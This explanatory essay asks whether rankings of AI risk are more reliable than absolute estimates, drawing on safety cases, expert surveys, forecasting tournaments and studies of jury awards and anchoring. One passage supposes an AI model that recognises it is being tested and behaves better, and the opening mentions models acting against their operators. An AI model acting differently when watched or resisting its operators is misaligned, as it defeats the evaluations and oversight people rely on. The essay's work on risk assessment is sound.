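# Can comparative judgments of AI safety be reliable when absolute risk estimates are not?

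## What is the difference between estimating a risk and comparing two risks?

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers do this for reactors and aircraft, and in recent years AI companies and governments have begun doing it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They worry most about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting against its operators in a way they cannot stop. Nobody has a long record of such events from which to estimate their likelihood, as insurers do for house fires. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks from frontier AI are.

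Someone who refuses to put a number on the danger of an AI system may still be willing to say which of two systems is more dangerous. Many people find that judgment easier, and several AI companies already use such comparisons to decide how much protection a model needs. Whether the comparison is more trustworthy than the number depends partly on the kind of comparison.

### Estimates, orders, differences and ratios

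An absolute risk estimate is a number for how likely or how large a harm is, and it is meaningful only if the harm and the period are stated. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give an example of a threshold that a developer might have to stay below, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. To check a model against that threshold directly, an assessor would have to find every important way the model could cause such an event, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. Overlooking any of them would make the total too low. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and because there is little evidence. They add that a comparison can still be meaningful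 when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

A comparative judgment is a judgment that one risk is greater than, smaller than or about equal to another. It can give only the order (A is riskier than B), or it can also give the difference (A's risk is half a percentage point higher) or the ratio (A is twice as risky). If p(A) and p(B) are the two probabilities, these three forms are p(A) > p(B), a value for p(A) − p(B), and a value for p(A) ÷ p(B).

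Errors in risk estimates affect the ratio, difference and order of two risks differently. Suppose two systems have true risks of 0.2% and 0.1%, and an expert whose estimates are always ten times too high gives 2% and 1%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has grown from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Another expert, who has a general dread of AI, adds a full percentage point to every estimate and gives 1.2% and 1.1%. The difference is now correct, but the ratio is wrong because the systems look almost equally risky. Both experts get the order right, as they would under any distortion that still gave the larger true risk the larger number. The order may therefore still be usable when nobody trusts the numbers, and an expert can give it without having any numbers in mind.

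The comparison is reliable, though, only if the expert's error is similar for both systems. If the true risks are 0.1% for A and 0.2% for B, and an expert overestimates A's risk tenfold but B's only twofold, the estimates are 1% and 0.4%, and the expert wrongly ranks A as the riskier system.

The order also gives little information. "A is riskier than B" is true whether the risks are 5% and 4% or one in a billion and one in two billion. Someone deciding whether to pay extra for the safer system needs the difference to work out how many accidents the money would prevent. Marginal risk, a term AI companies use often, is also a difference. Williams and colleagues define it as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, which is whatever system or state of the world one compares with. A company that calls its model's marginal risk "small" is therefore making a claim about size, which can't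 be supported by knowing only which risk is larger.

### Three experts and two designs

Suppose three experts consider two designs for an AI system, A and B, and each estimates the chance that a system of each design will cause a serious accident in its first year of use. The figures are invented.

| Expert | Design A | Design B | Difference (A − B) | Ratio (A ÷ B) | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
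| Optimist | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.08 points | 5 | B |
| Moderate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 2 | B |
| Pessimist | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 1.25 | B |

The experts' highest estimate of the risk from design A is 100 times their lowest, and for design B it is 400 times, so the estimates are nearly useless as measures of absolute risk. The experts agree a little more on the difference between the two risks, where the largest figure is 25 times the smallest, and more still on the ratio, where the figures are within a factor of four of each other. They all rank B as the safer design.

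The comparison works only because each expert assessed both designs. If the optimist had assessed only A and the pessimist only B, their estimates would have been 0.1% and 8%, and A would have looked 80 times safer. The ranking would have reflected the experts' temperaments much more than the designs.

The agreement doesn't help with every decision either. Under a rule that permits any design with a risk below 1%, the optimist would allow both designs, the moderate would allow only B, and the pessimist would allow neither. All three would choose B if they had to choose one, but they would still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

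It is also easier to agree on an order than on a number. Leaving ties aside, two designs can be ranked in only two ways, so three experts who each tossed a coin would all give the same ranking one time in four. If they guessed percentages instead, they would rarely all match. Ten designs can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so full agreement would be much less likely to be luck. Any claim that experts "agree more" on rankings has to account for the agreement expected by chance.

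### Why agreement does not prove that B is safer

Reliability is how far judgments agree with each other, whether they come from different judges or from one judge repeating the task. Validity is how far they agree with the truth. Poor reliability limits validity. If three estimates of one risk are spread over a factor of a hundred, at most one of them can be close. But reliable judgments can still be wrong, because judges can all make the same mistake.

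In the example, suppose all three experts prefer design B because it includes an automatic monitor that halts the system when it misbehaves. Suppose also that once the monitor is running, the human operators stop paying attention, and the monitor misses a kind of failure that they used to catch. The true risks might then be 1% for A and 3% for B, so all three experts would have the order wrong. Their absolute estimates would be better in one respect. The true value for each design lies inside the range of their figures, and the width of that range was at least a warning that they did not know the risks, whereas their unanimous ranking gave no sign of this.

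How much weight the experts' agreement deserves depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose each of the three has a 70% chance of ordering two designs correctly, and either design is equally likely beforehand to be the safer one. If they judge independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. When they agree, the odds that they are right are therefore 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%. But if all three took their view of monitors from the same influential paper, they count as one judge, and the probability stays at 70%. A reader who sees only the three matching answers cannot tell which case applies.

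Many advisers can make the same mistaken comparison of risks. For much of the twentieth century, books of advice told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), a systematic review, found such recommendations in books published between 1943 and 1988, and traced them to extrapolation from an untested theory. Pooled results from studies available by 1970 put the odds of sudden infant death about 2.9 times higher for babies sleeping on their fronts than for those on their backs, though with a wide margin of uncertainty (from 1.15 to 7.47). The reviewers calculated that a proper review of the evidence from 1970 onwards might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. The advice was widespread, though not unanimous, and its judgment about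 which position was safer was wrong for decades. The evidence that overturned it was also a comparison, but one drawn from data. An odds ratio of 2.9 shows which position is worse and by how much, but not how many babies die.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, tested whether agreement among experts is a sign of accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, used 40 panels with a total of 698 experts, who had given estimates and ranges for 586 quantities whose true values were known or later became known. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel did. Panels whose experts tended to err on the same side of the truth gave less trustworthy ranges, but their averaged estimates had somewhat smaller percentage errors, so the direction of the effect depended on how success was measured. Cooke also examined whether individual experts' ranges caught or missed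 the true values along with those of their colleagues. The experts who agreed most with the others in this sense tended to be more accurate than their colleagues in panels that were accurate on the whole, but less accurate in inaccurate panels. The experts estimated quantities rather than ranking them, so the study doesn't show whether agreement on an order is a better sign of truth than agreement on a number.

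### Safety cases, absolute and relative

The distinction matters in practice because of safety cases. The British Ministry of Defence's standard, which AISI quotes, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of requiring companies to follow fixed design rules. Companies instead had to explain why their systems were safe enough, and readers were to assume a system was unsafe until the explanation convinced them. In the nuclear industry, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a plant.

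AI developers do not yet have safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that reaching the rigor of those industries will be hard. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners in older industries consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that critics think they can create false assurance.

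A safety case is often divided into claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as material that establishes facts, and an argument as the link between the two. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The evidence might be that the model failed most of a set of laboratory questions that trained biologists can answer. The argument would have to show why failing those questions rules out giving useful guidance. The developer might argue, for instance, that the questions cover the steps where beginners get stuck and that the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. The case can fail even when the test results are sound, if the argument does not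 connect them to the claim.

The main claim of an absolute safety case is that the risk is below a fixed level, while that of a relative safety case is that the system is no more dangerous than a named baseline. For a single AI model, X, the two claims might read as follows.

> *Absolute:* In its planned public release, model X has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

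> *Relative:* In its planned public release, model X is no more likely to cause such an event than model Y, which the same company released last year.

The relative claim is only about how the two models' risks rank. People can argue for it by giving both models the same tests and comparing the results, without estimating the chance of a thousand deaths. Lee and colleagues recommend such claims when people can't quantify absolute safety but can still infer relative safety. However, how safe X must be for the claim to hold depends on how safe Y is. If Y has a 1 in 100 chance of causing such an event, X can have the same chance and the claim is still true.

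Some baselines are much better known than others. Buhl and colleagues mention the common objective that a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver. Crash rates for human drivers are well documented, so a reader who accepts the comparison also learns the rough upper limit of the car's risk. Last year's AI model has no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate its risk. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies relevant to AI safety cases and found that comparative claims often relied on a "no worse than" baseline without stating what assurance there was about the baseline system itself.

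Their example of a relative claim is also limited to test scores, since it compares a system with its predecessor "on relevant misuse benchmarks and consistency metrics". Even a developer who proved that claim beyond doubt would still need to argue separately that the model with the better scores is less dangerous.

Two questions remain, and a yes to one would not settle the other. Do experts rank risks more consistently than they estimate them? If they do, does that make relative safety cases sounder?

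## How unreliable are absolute estimates of AI risk?

Experts' published estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom), range from almost zero to almost certain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several of them. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

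Some of these people are answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could hold all three views without contradiction if they thought regulation or a slowdown was very likely.

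### What surveys and tournaments have found

Surveys at least put the same question to many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought the framing itself promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

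Forecasters who had months to argue with each other also disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in the near future. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). Few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid participants for persuading others.

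The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed strongly, so this 250-fold gap doesn't measure the spread among experts in general, though Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites it as a sign of how little agreement there is.

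The Forecasting Research Institute now also questions a standing panel of experts. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios, one of slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

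*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. It mainly aimed to prioritize 24 hazards, but it also produced probabilities. The highest figure in the table below is for "dangerous capabilities", including deception, weapons development and cyberattack skills. That figure assumes that governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks.

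| Study | Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38%; middle half about 0% to 1% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%; middle half spans 19 points |
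| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

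Different definitions help explain why Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 while the institute's panel gives 1%. Saeri and colleagues would count a financial loss of just over $100 billion, while the institute's question requires more than 800 million deaths. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a hazard above or below 10%.

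### Disagreement, wording and missing outcomes

Disagreement between experts is only part of the problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that it made up about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half was individual experts' stated uncertainty about their own forecasts. That uncertainty would remain even if the experts agreed on a central estimate, and they might still agree on something false, as many people who wrote advice on infant sleep once did.

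Answers also depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for a version about AI advances in general, but 10% among the 661 researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. People's fondness for round numbers may exaggerate the difference between the medians, but the mean was also higher for the loss-of-control version, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%, and chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large. No researcher saw more than one version, so the survey directly shows only that groups' answers shift with the wording, though it is hard to see how they could unless individuals' answers did too.

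Grace and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked about dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* the corresponding year was 2116. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who saw examples of the odds of other rare events gave much lower figures, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less affected by how a question is asked, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

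Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% from an audience at Harvard University, for a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered a slightly different question more than two years later, so wording alone can't explain the gap.

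The third fault is that nobody can score the estimates, because the catastrophes have not happened. Other AI forecasts can be scored. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Results from a few hundred such questions would be strong evidence of who forecasts well, though a single result is weak evidence.

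A decade without catastrophe would be much less informative. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and another gives 0.1%. The first is then giving a 90% chance of no catastrophe, and the second 99.9%. If none happens, someone who trusted both equally at the start should now favor the second by only 53 to 47, even though their estimates differed a hundredfold. A catastrophe would be strong evidence in favor of the first forecaster, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

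Collecting a longer safety record improves an estimate of a rare risk only slowly. If a harm has probability *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. Showing with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a system meets a limit of 1 in 10 million per year would therefore take about 30 million years of operation without the harm. Manufacturers of ordinary machines can shorten the wait by running thousands of identical machines at once. AI companies also run many copies of a model, but they replace it long before they could build up such a record, and conditions in the world change too.

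### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster has three ways to convince a skeptic. The first is to generalize from similar events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how an impact's size relates to its frequency, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to point to a good track record, but success at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare risks.

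Narayanan and Kapoor support this last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster reports the true probability of every event. The other also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. The two forecasters predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of doing better under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

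Those numbers depend heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. So we can detect exaggeration of rare risks if we have enough questions about rare events whose outcomes are known. For AI catastrophes, we have neither a thousand resolved questions nor a good reason to think that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over.

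Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should be able to justify restrictions on people's freedom with reasons the public can examine, and that a number based on intuition is not such a reason. They suspect that the estimates are too high on average, since people who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that produce the estimates. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

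A government acts on some view of the risk whether it restricts AI companies or leaves them alone, since leaving them alone is wise only if the danger is small enough. One reader made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they could be confident that restrictions were unnecessary if the forecasts were so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof is on those who want the restrictions, but ignorance about the risk doesn't establish that the burden belongs there. Under the safety-case tradition, whoever builds the system bears the burden, so the same ignorance leads to the opposite conclusion.

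They go further and say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. This claim compares two policies, so their position is consistent only if comparative judgments can be sound when absolute estimates are not.

Rough numbers can also be good enough for some decisions. With about 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters may have vastly overestimated the risk, but a figure a hundred times lower would still imply about 300,000. A cheap precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth taking at either figure. Halting AI development would be extremely costly, and could easily be worth it at one figure but not the other. The estimates are therefore of some use for judging cheap measures and much less for expensive ones, and they are useful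 for cheap measures only if the true risk isn't lower by many more factors of ten.

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts for more than one number. If you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of the six faces has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the first fraction, 1/6, the *Belief* in rolling a star and the second, 4/6, its *Plausibility*. The gap between them is due to ignorance. Similarly, a stated 25% probability of AI catastrophe might come from an expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. It might also come from one who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and otherwise ignorant, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. The extra numbers would let a policymaker distinguish the two experts, although nobody can check those numbers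 against outcomes either.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Engineers usually estimate the probability of a nuclear accident by tracing the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. Teams that use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, can still disagree about the same plant. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for AI developers and regulators. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also calls for developers to lay out the path from hazard to harm before estimating likelihoods. It criticizes published work for mostly measuring what models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate.

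Breaking a harm into steps lets two experts who disagree about the total find out which step they disagree about, and sometimes lets a laboratory result replace a guess. But multiplying the probabilities of the steps also multiplies their uncertainties. Suppose, with invented figures, that a biological attack requires four things to happen in a given year: a group attempts one, an AI model gives it help it could not have found elsewhere, the group makes a working weapon, and the release kills at least 1,000 people. An expert gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, but thinks the true figure for each could be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

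| | Each step | All four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| Middle | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| High | 30% | about 1 in 120 |

A tenfold range at each of the four steps becomes a ten-thousandfold range for the whole chain. If the expert's errors at each step were independent, some would be too high and others too low, and the likely range would shrink to about a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. But someone who is too gloomy about AI at one step will probably be too gloomy at the next. The events can also be linked, since a group skilled enough to make the weapon may also be good at releasing it. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates tend to neglect such dependencies.

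*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a Future Fund contest, calculates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by combining a series of conditional probabilities, and arrives at a best estimate of 1.6%. But Bates mainly argues that a single average is misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to present the whole distribution, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The contest's error bars ran from 7% to 35%.

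A simpler case shows how an average can mislead. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is about 1.1%, eleven times the more likely value. Almost all of that average comes from the less likely possibility. The average is still needed to calculate expected deaths, but 0.1% is a better guide to which kind of world we probably live in.

For AI, even the list of steps is doubtful. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can divide a power grid into parts and combine the parts' failure rates, but can't do the same with a modern AI model. They add that a model may also fail in ways nobody listed. They therefore ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Broad bands reflect what assessors know more accurately, but they don't account for a route to disaster that nobody listed.

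## Why might a comparison be more reliable than an estimate?

Assessors who overlook a route to disaster will underestimate the risk of any AI system that could take it. If the route is equally open to two systems, the assessors will underestimate both risks but may still rank the systems correctly. The reliability of such a ranking depends partly on statistics, but also on how people turn a judgment into a number and whether anyone can sensibly rank two risks without numbers for them.

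### When errors cancel

Estimates of rare risks are often wrong by factors of ten or more, so base-10 logarithms are convenient here. A risk of 1 in 1,000 has a logarithm of −3, and a risk of 1 in 100 has one of −2. A judge who says 1 in 100 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 has made an error of +1, or one order of magnitude. If *a* and *b* are the true log risks of systems A and B, the judge's log estimates are *a* + *e*(A) and *b* + *e*(B), where *e*(A) and *e*(B) are the errors. Subtracting the second from the first gives the true gap, *a* − *b*, plus the difference between the errors, *e*(A) − *e*(B).

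Assume that each error averages zero and has the same variance, σ², and that the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 1 if the judge always makes the same error about both systems, and 0 if the error about one gives no clue to the error about the other. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so the variance of the error in the comparison is

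> σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

When the correlation between the errors, ρ, is 1, the errors cancel completely. When ρ is 0, the difference contains two unrelated errors, so its variance is twice that of a single estimate. The variance of the difference equals that of a single estimate when ρ is 0.5. Below 0.5, the judge knows the ratio of the two risks less precisely than either risk.

Getting the order right is easier than getting the ratio right. Suppose the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a σ of 1.5 orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of the estimates will be within a factor of 32 of the truth, and about one in twenty will be off by a factor of roughly 900 or more. Errors that large are plausible for AI catastrophes, since the skeptical and concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration differed 250-fold.

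Suppose also that A is really ten times as risky as B, a gap of 1 on the log scale. If ρ is 0.9, the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of √0.45, or 0.67. The true gap is about 1.5 times as large, and the judge gets the order right about 93% of the time. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation is 2.12 and the judge is right about 68% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%. The same calculation for other gaps gives these chances of a correct order:

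| True ratio of the risks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 56% | 58% | 67% |
| 10 to 1 | 68% | 75% | 93% |
| 100 to 1 | 83% | 91% | over 99% |

Comparison helps most when the two items share most of their unknowns and one is much riskier than the other. If a new AI model is twice as dangerous as the last one, a judge will rank them wrongly about a third of the time even when ρ is 0.9.

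The four-step biological attack described earlier shows how the errors in two estimates might be correlated. Suppose an expert compares two AI models that differ only at the second step, in how much they help the attackers. The expert's errors about the other three steps are then the same for both models. If all four steps are equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the two estimates share three-quarters of their error variance, so ρ is 0.75 and the expert has about an 83% chance of correctly ranking two models whose risks differ tenfold. If the expert instead compared one model's biological risk with another's risk of crashing a power grid, the estimates would share far fewer errors, so less would cancel out.

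The formula also assumes that the judge is equally uncertain about both systems, but people often compare something new with something familiar. Suppose σ is 1.5 for the new system and 0.5 for the familiar one. Even if the errors are perfectly correlated, the error about the new system is three times as large, so two-thirds of it remains after subtraction. The judge then ranks a tenfold gap correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 100% if the uncertainties were equal.

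A bias against one of the systems is worse. A judge who fears unfamiliar systems will, on average, overestimate their risk. If the unfamiliar system is the safer one and the bias is larger than the true gap, the judge will usually get the order wrong, and cancelling the other errors will make that mistake more consistent. A test can introduce the same kind of bias, for instance if one AI model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better, while the other does not.

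Errors can also be shared among *judges*, which does not make their comparisons more accurate. With a tenfold gap and ρ at 0, one judge is right 68% of the time. Averaging the estimates of 25 judges with independent errors would raise that to about 99%. But if half the variance in the comparison comes from a belief the judges share, such as a theory they all learned as students, even an unlimited number of judges would be right only about 75% of the time. If the judges share all of their error, they will agree unanimously and still be right only 68% of the time. A panel's agreement can therefore rise either because its members' mistakes about the two systems cancel or because its members share a mistake about one system.

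### The same order on different scales

People may also agree about an order but express it on different scales. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied this problem in American punitive damages, which a court orders a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation, to punish and deter. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) describe the same experiment for a legal audience in *Assessing Punitive Damages*. They recruited 899 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Each read ten cases in which an injured customer sued a company. The 28 versions of the cases varied the size of the company and sometimes the severity of the injury, and they told everyone to assume that the customer would already receive $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and another rated how severely the company deserved punishment,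 both from 0 to 6. A third group set the punitive damages in dollars.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and taking the median as the verdict. They did this repeatedly and checked how closely one set of 28 verdicts matched another. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. In one case, 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

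Two groups can rank cases in much the same order even when one gives higher ratings overall. Women wanted somewhat more severe punishment than men, by 0.37 points on average, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings of the cases was 0.974.

Sunstein and colleagues compare the dollar awards to an experiment in which people rate the loudness of sounds with any numbers they like. One listener might call two sounds 200 and 500, while another calls them 10 and 25. Their numbers differ twentyfold, but both listeners mean that the second sound is 2.5 times as loud as the first. Psychologists often prevent such differences by fixing the number for one reference sound, called a modulus. Jurors have no modulus for outrage, so they may agree that one company behaved much worse than another without any shared idea of whether the worse behavior deserves $1 million or $10 million.

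Estimates of rare catastrophes may have the same problem. Although probabilities must fall between 0 and 1, the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion is wide, and few people know where in that range a vague sense of danger belongs. The college graduates who gave much lower estimates of AI risk after seeing the odds of other rare events may have been using those odds as a modulus, or reference point. They might also have learned something from the examples, so the result doesn't prove that only their use of the scale changed.

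The jury experiment is weaker evidence for comparison than it first appears. Nobody in it ranked the cases directly. The people who agreed most also gave numbers, but on a short scale with labeled ends. A few enormous awards, which strongly affect a correlation, also partly explain the large difference between 0.89 and 0.42. Sunstein and colleagues accept another team's finding that the *logarithms* of real awards are fairly predictable, though they point out that defendants pay in dollars. The logarithm is more relevant for risks, where an error of a factor of ten matters more than an error of a few percentage points. The experiment also measured only reliability, since there is no true amount of punitive damages to check the answers against. The high correlations were for medians of 12 people, and individuals disagreed much more.

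Discussion may not solve the problem either. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a later series of about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries, in which deliberation made the awards larger and more variable.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for products without changing how they ranked them. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they asked whether the students would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The students had a real chance of buying one of the products, depending partly on their answers.

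The fifth of the students with the highest social security numbers offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16.09. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The ratios were also fairly stable. In each fifth of the students, the average offer for the better wine was between 1.3 and 1.6 times the offer for the ordinary wine, although the offers themselves roughly tripled from the lowest fifth to the highest.

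The students could easily compare the wines because they knew which had the higher rating. The order was less stable across different kinds of product. The lowest group offered more for a design book than for the better wine, while the highest group offered more for the wine. With only about 11 students in each group, that difference may be due to chance, but these results still can't show that people rank unlike things as consistently as they rank two wines.

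Another of the experiments did include a ranking of unlike things. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered a price taken from their social security number, then named the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise for 100, 300 or 600 seconds. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with low numbers. They then ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone bad. Although the prices differed with the social security number, it had no detectable effect on where students ranked the noise. A sample of this size could have missed a small effect.

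The same experiment shows why one judge should assess both items. Some students priced the shortest noise first, and the rest started with the longest. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises. But the students who started with the shortest noise wanted $5.56 for 300 seconds, while those who started with the longest wanted only $5.16 for 600 seconds. Anyone who compared these two prices would conclude that the noise was less unpleasant when it lasted twice as long.

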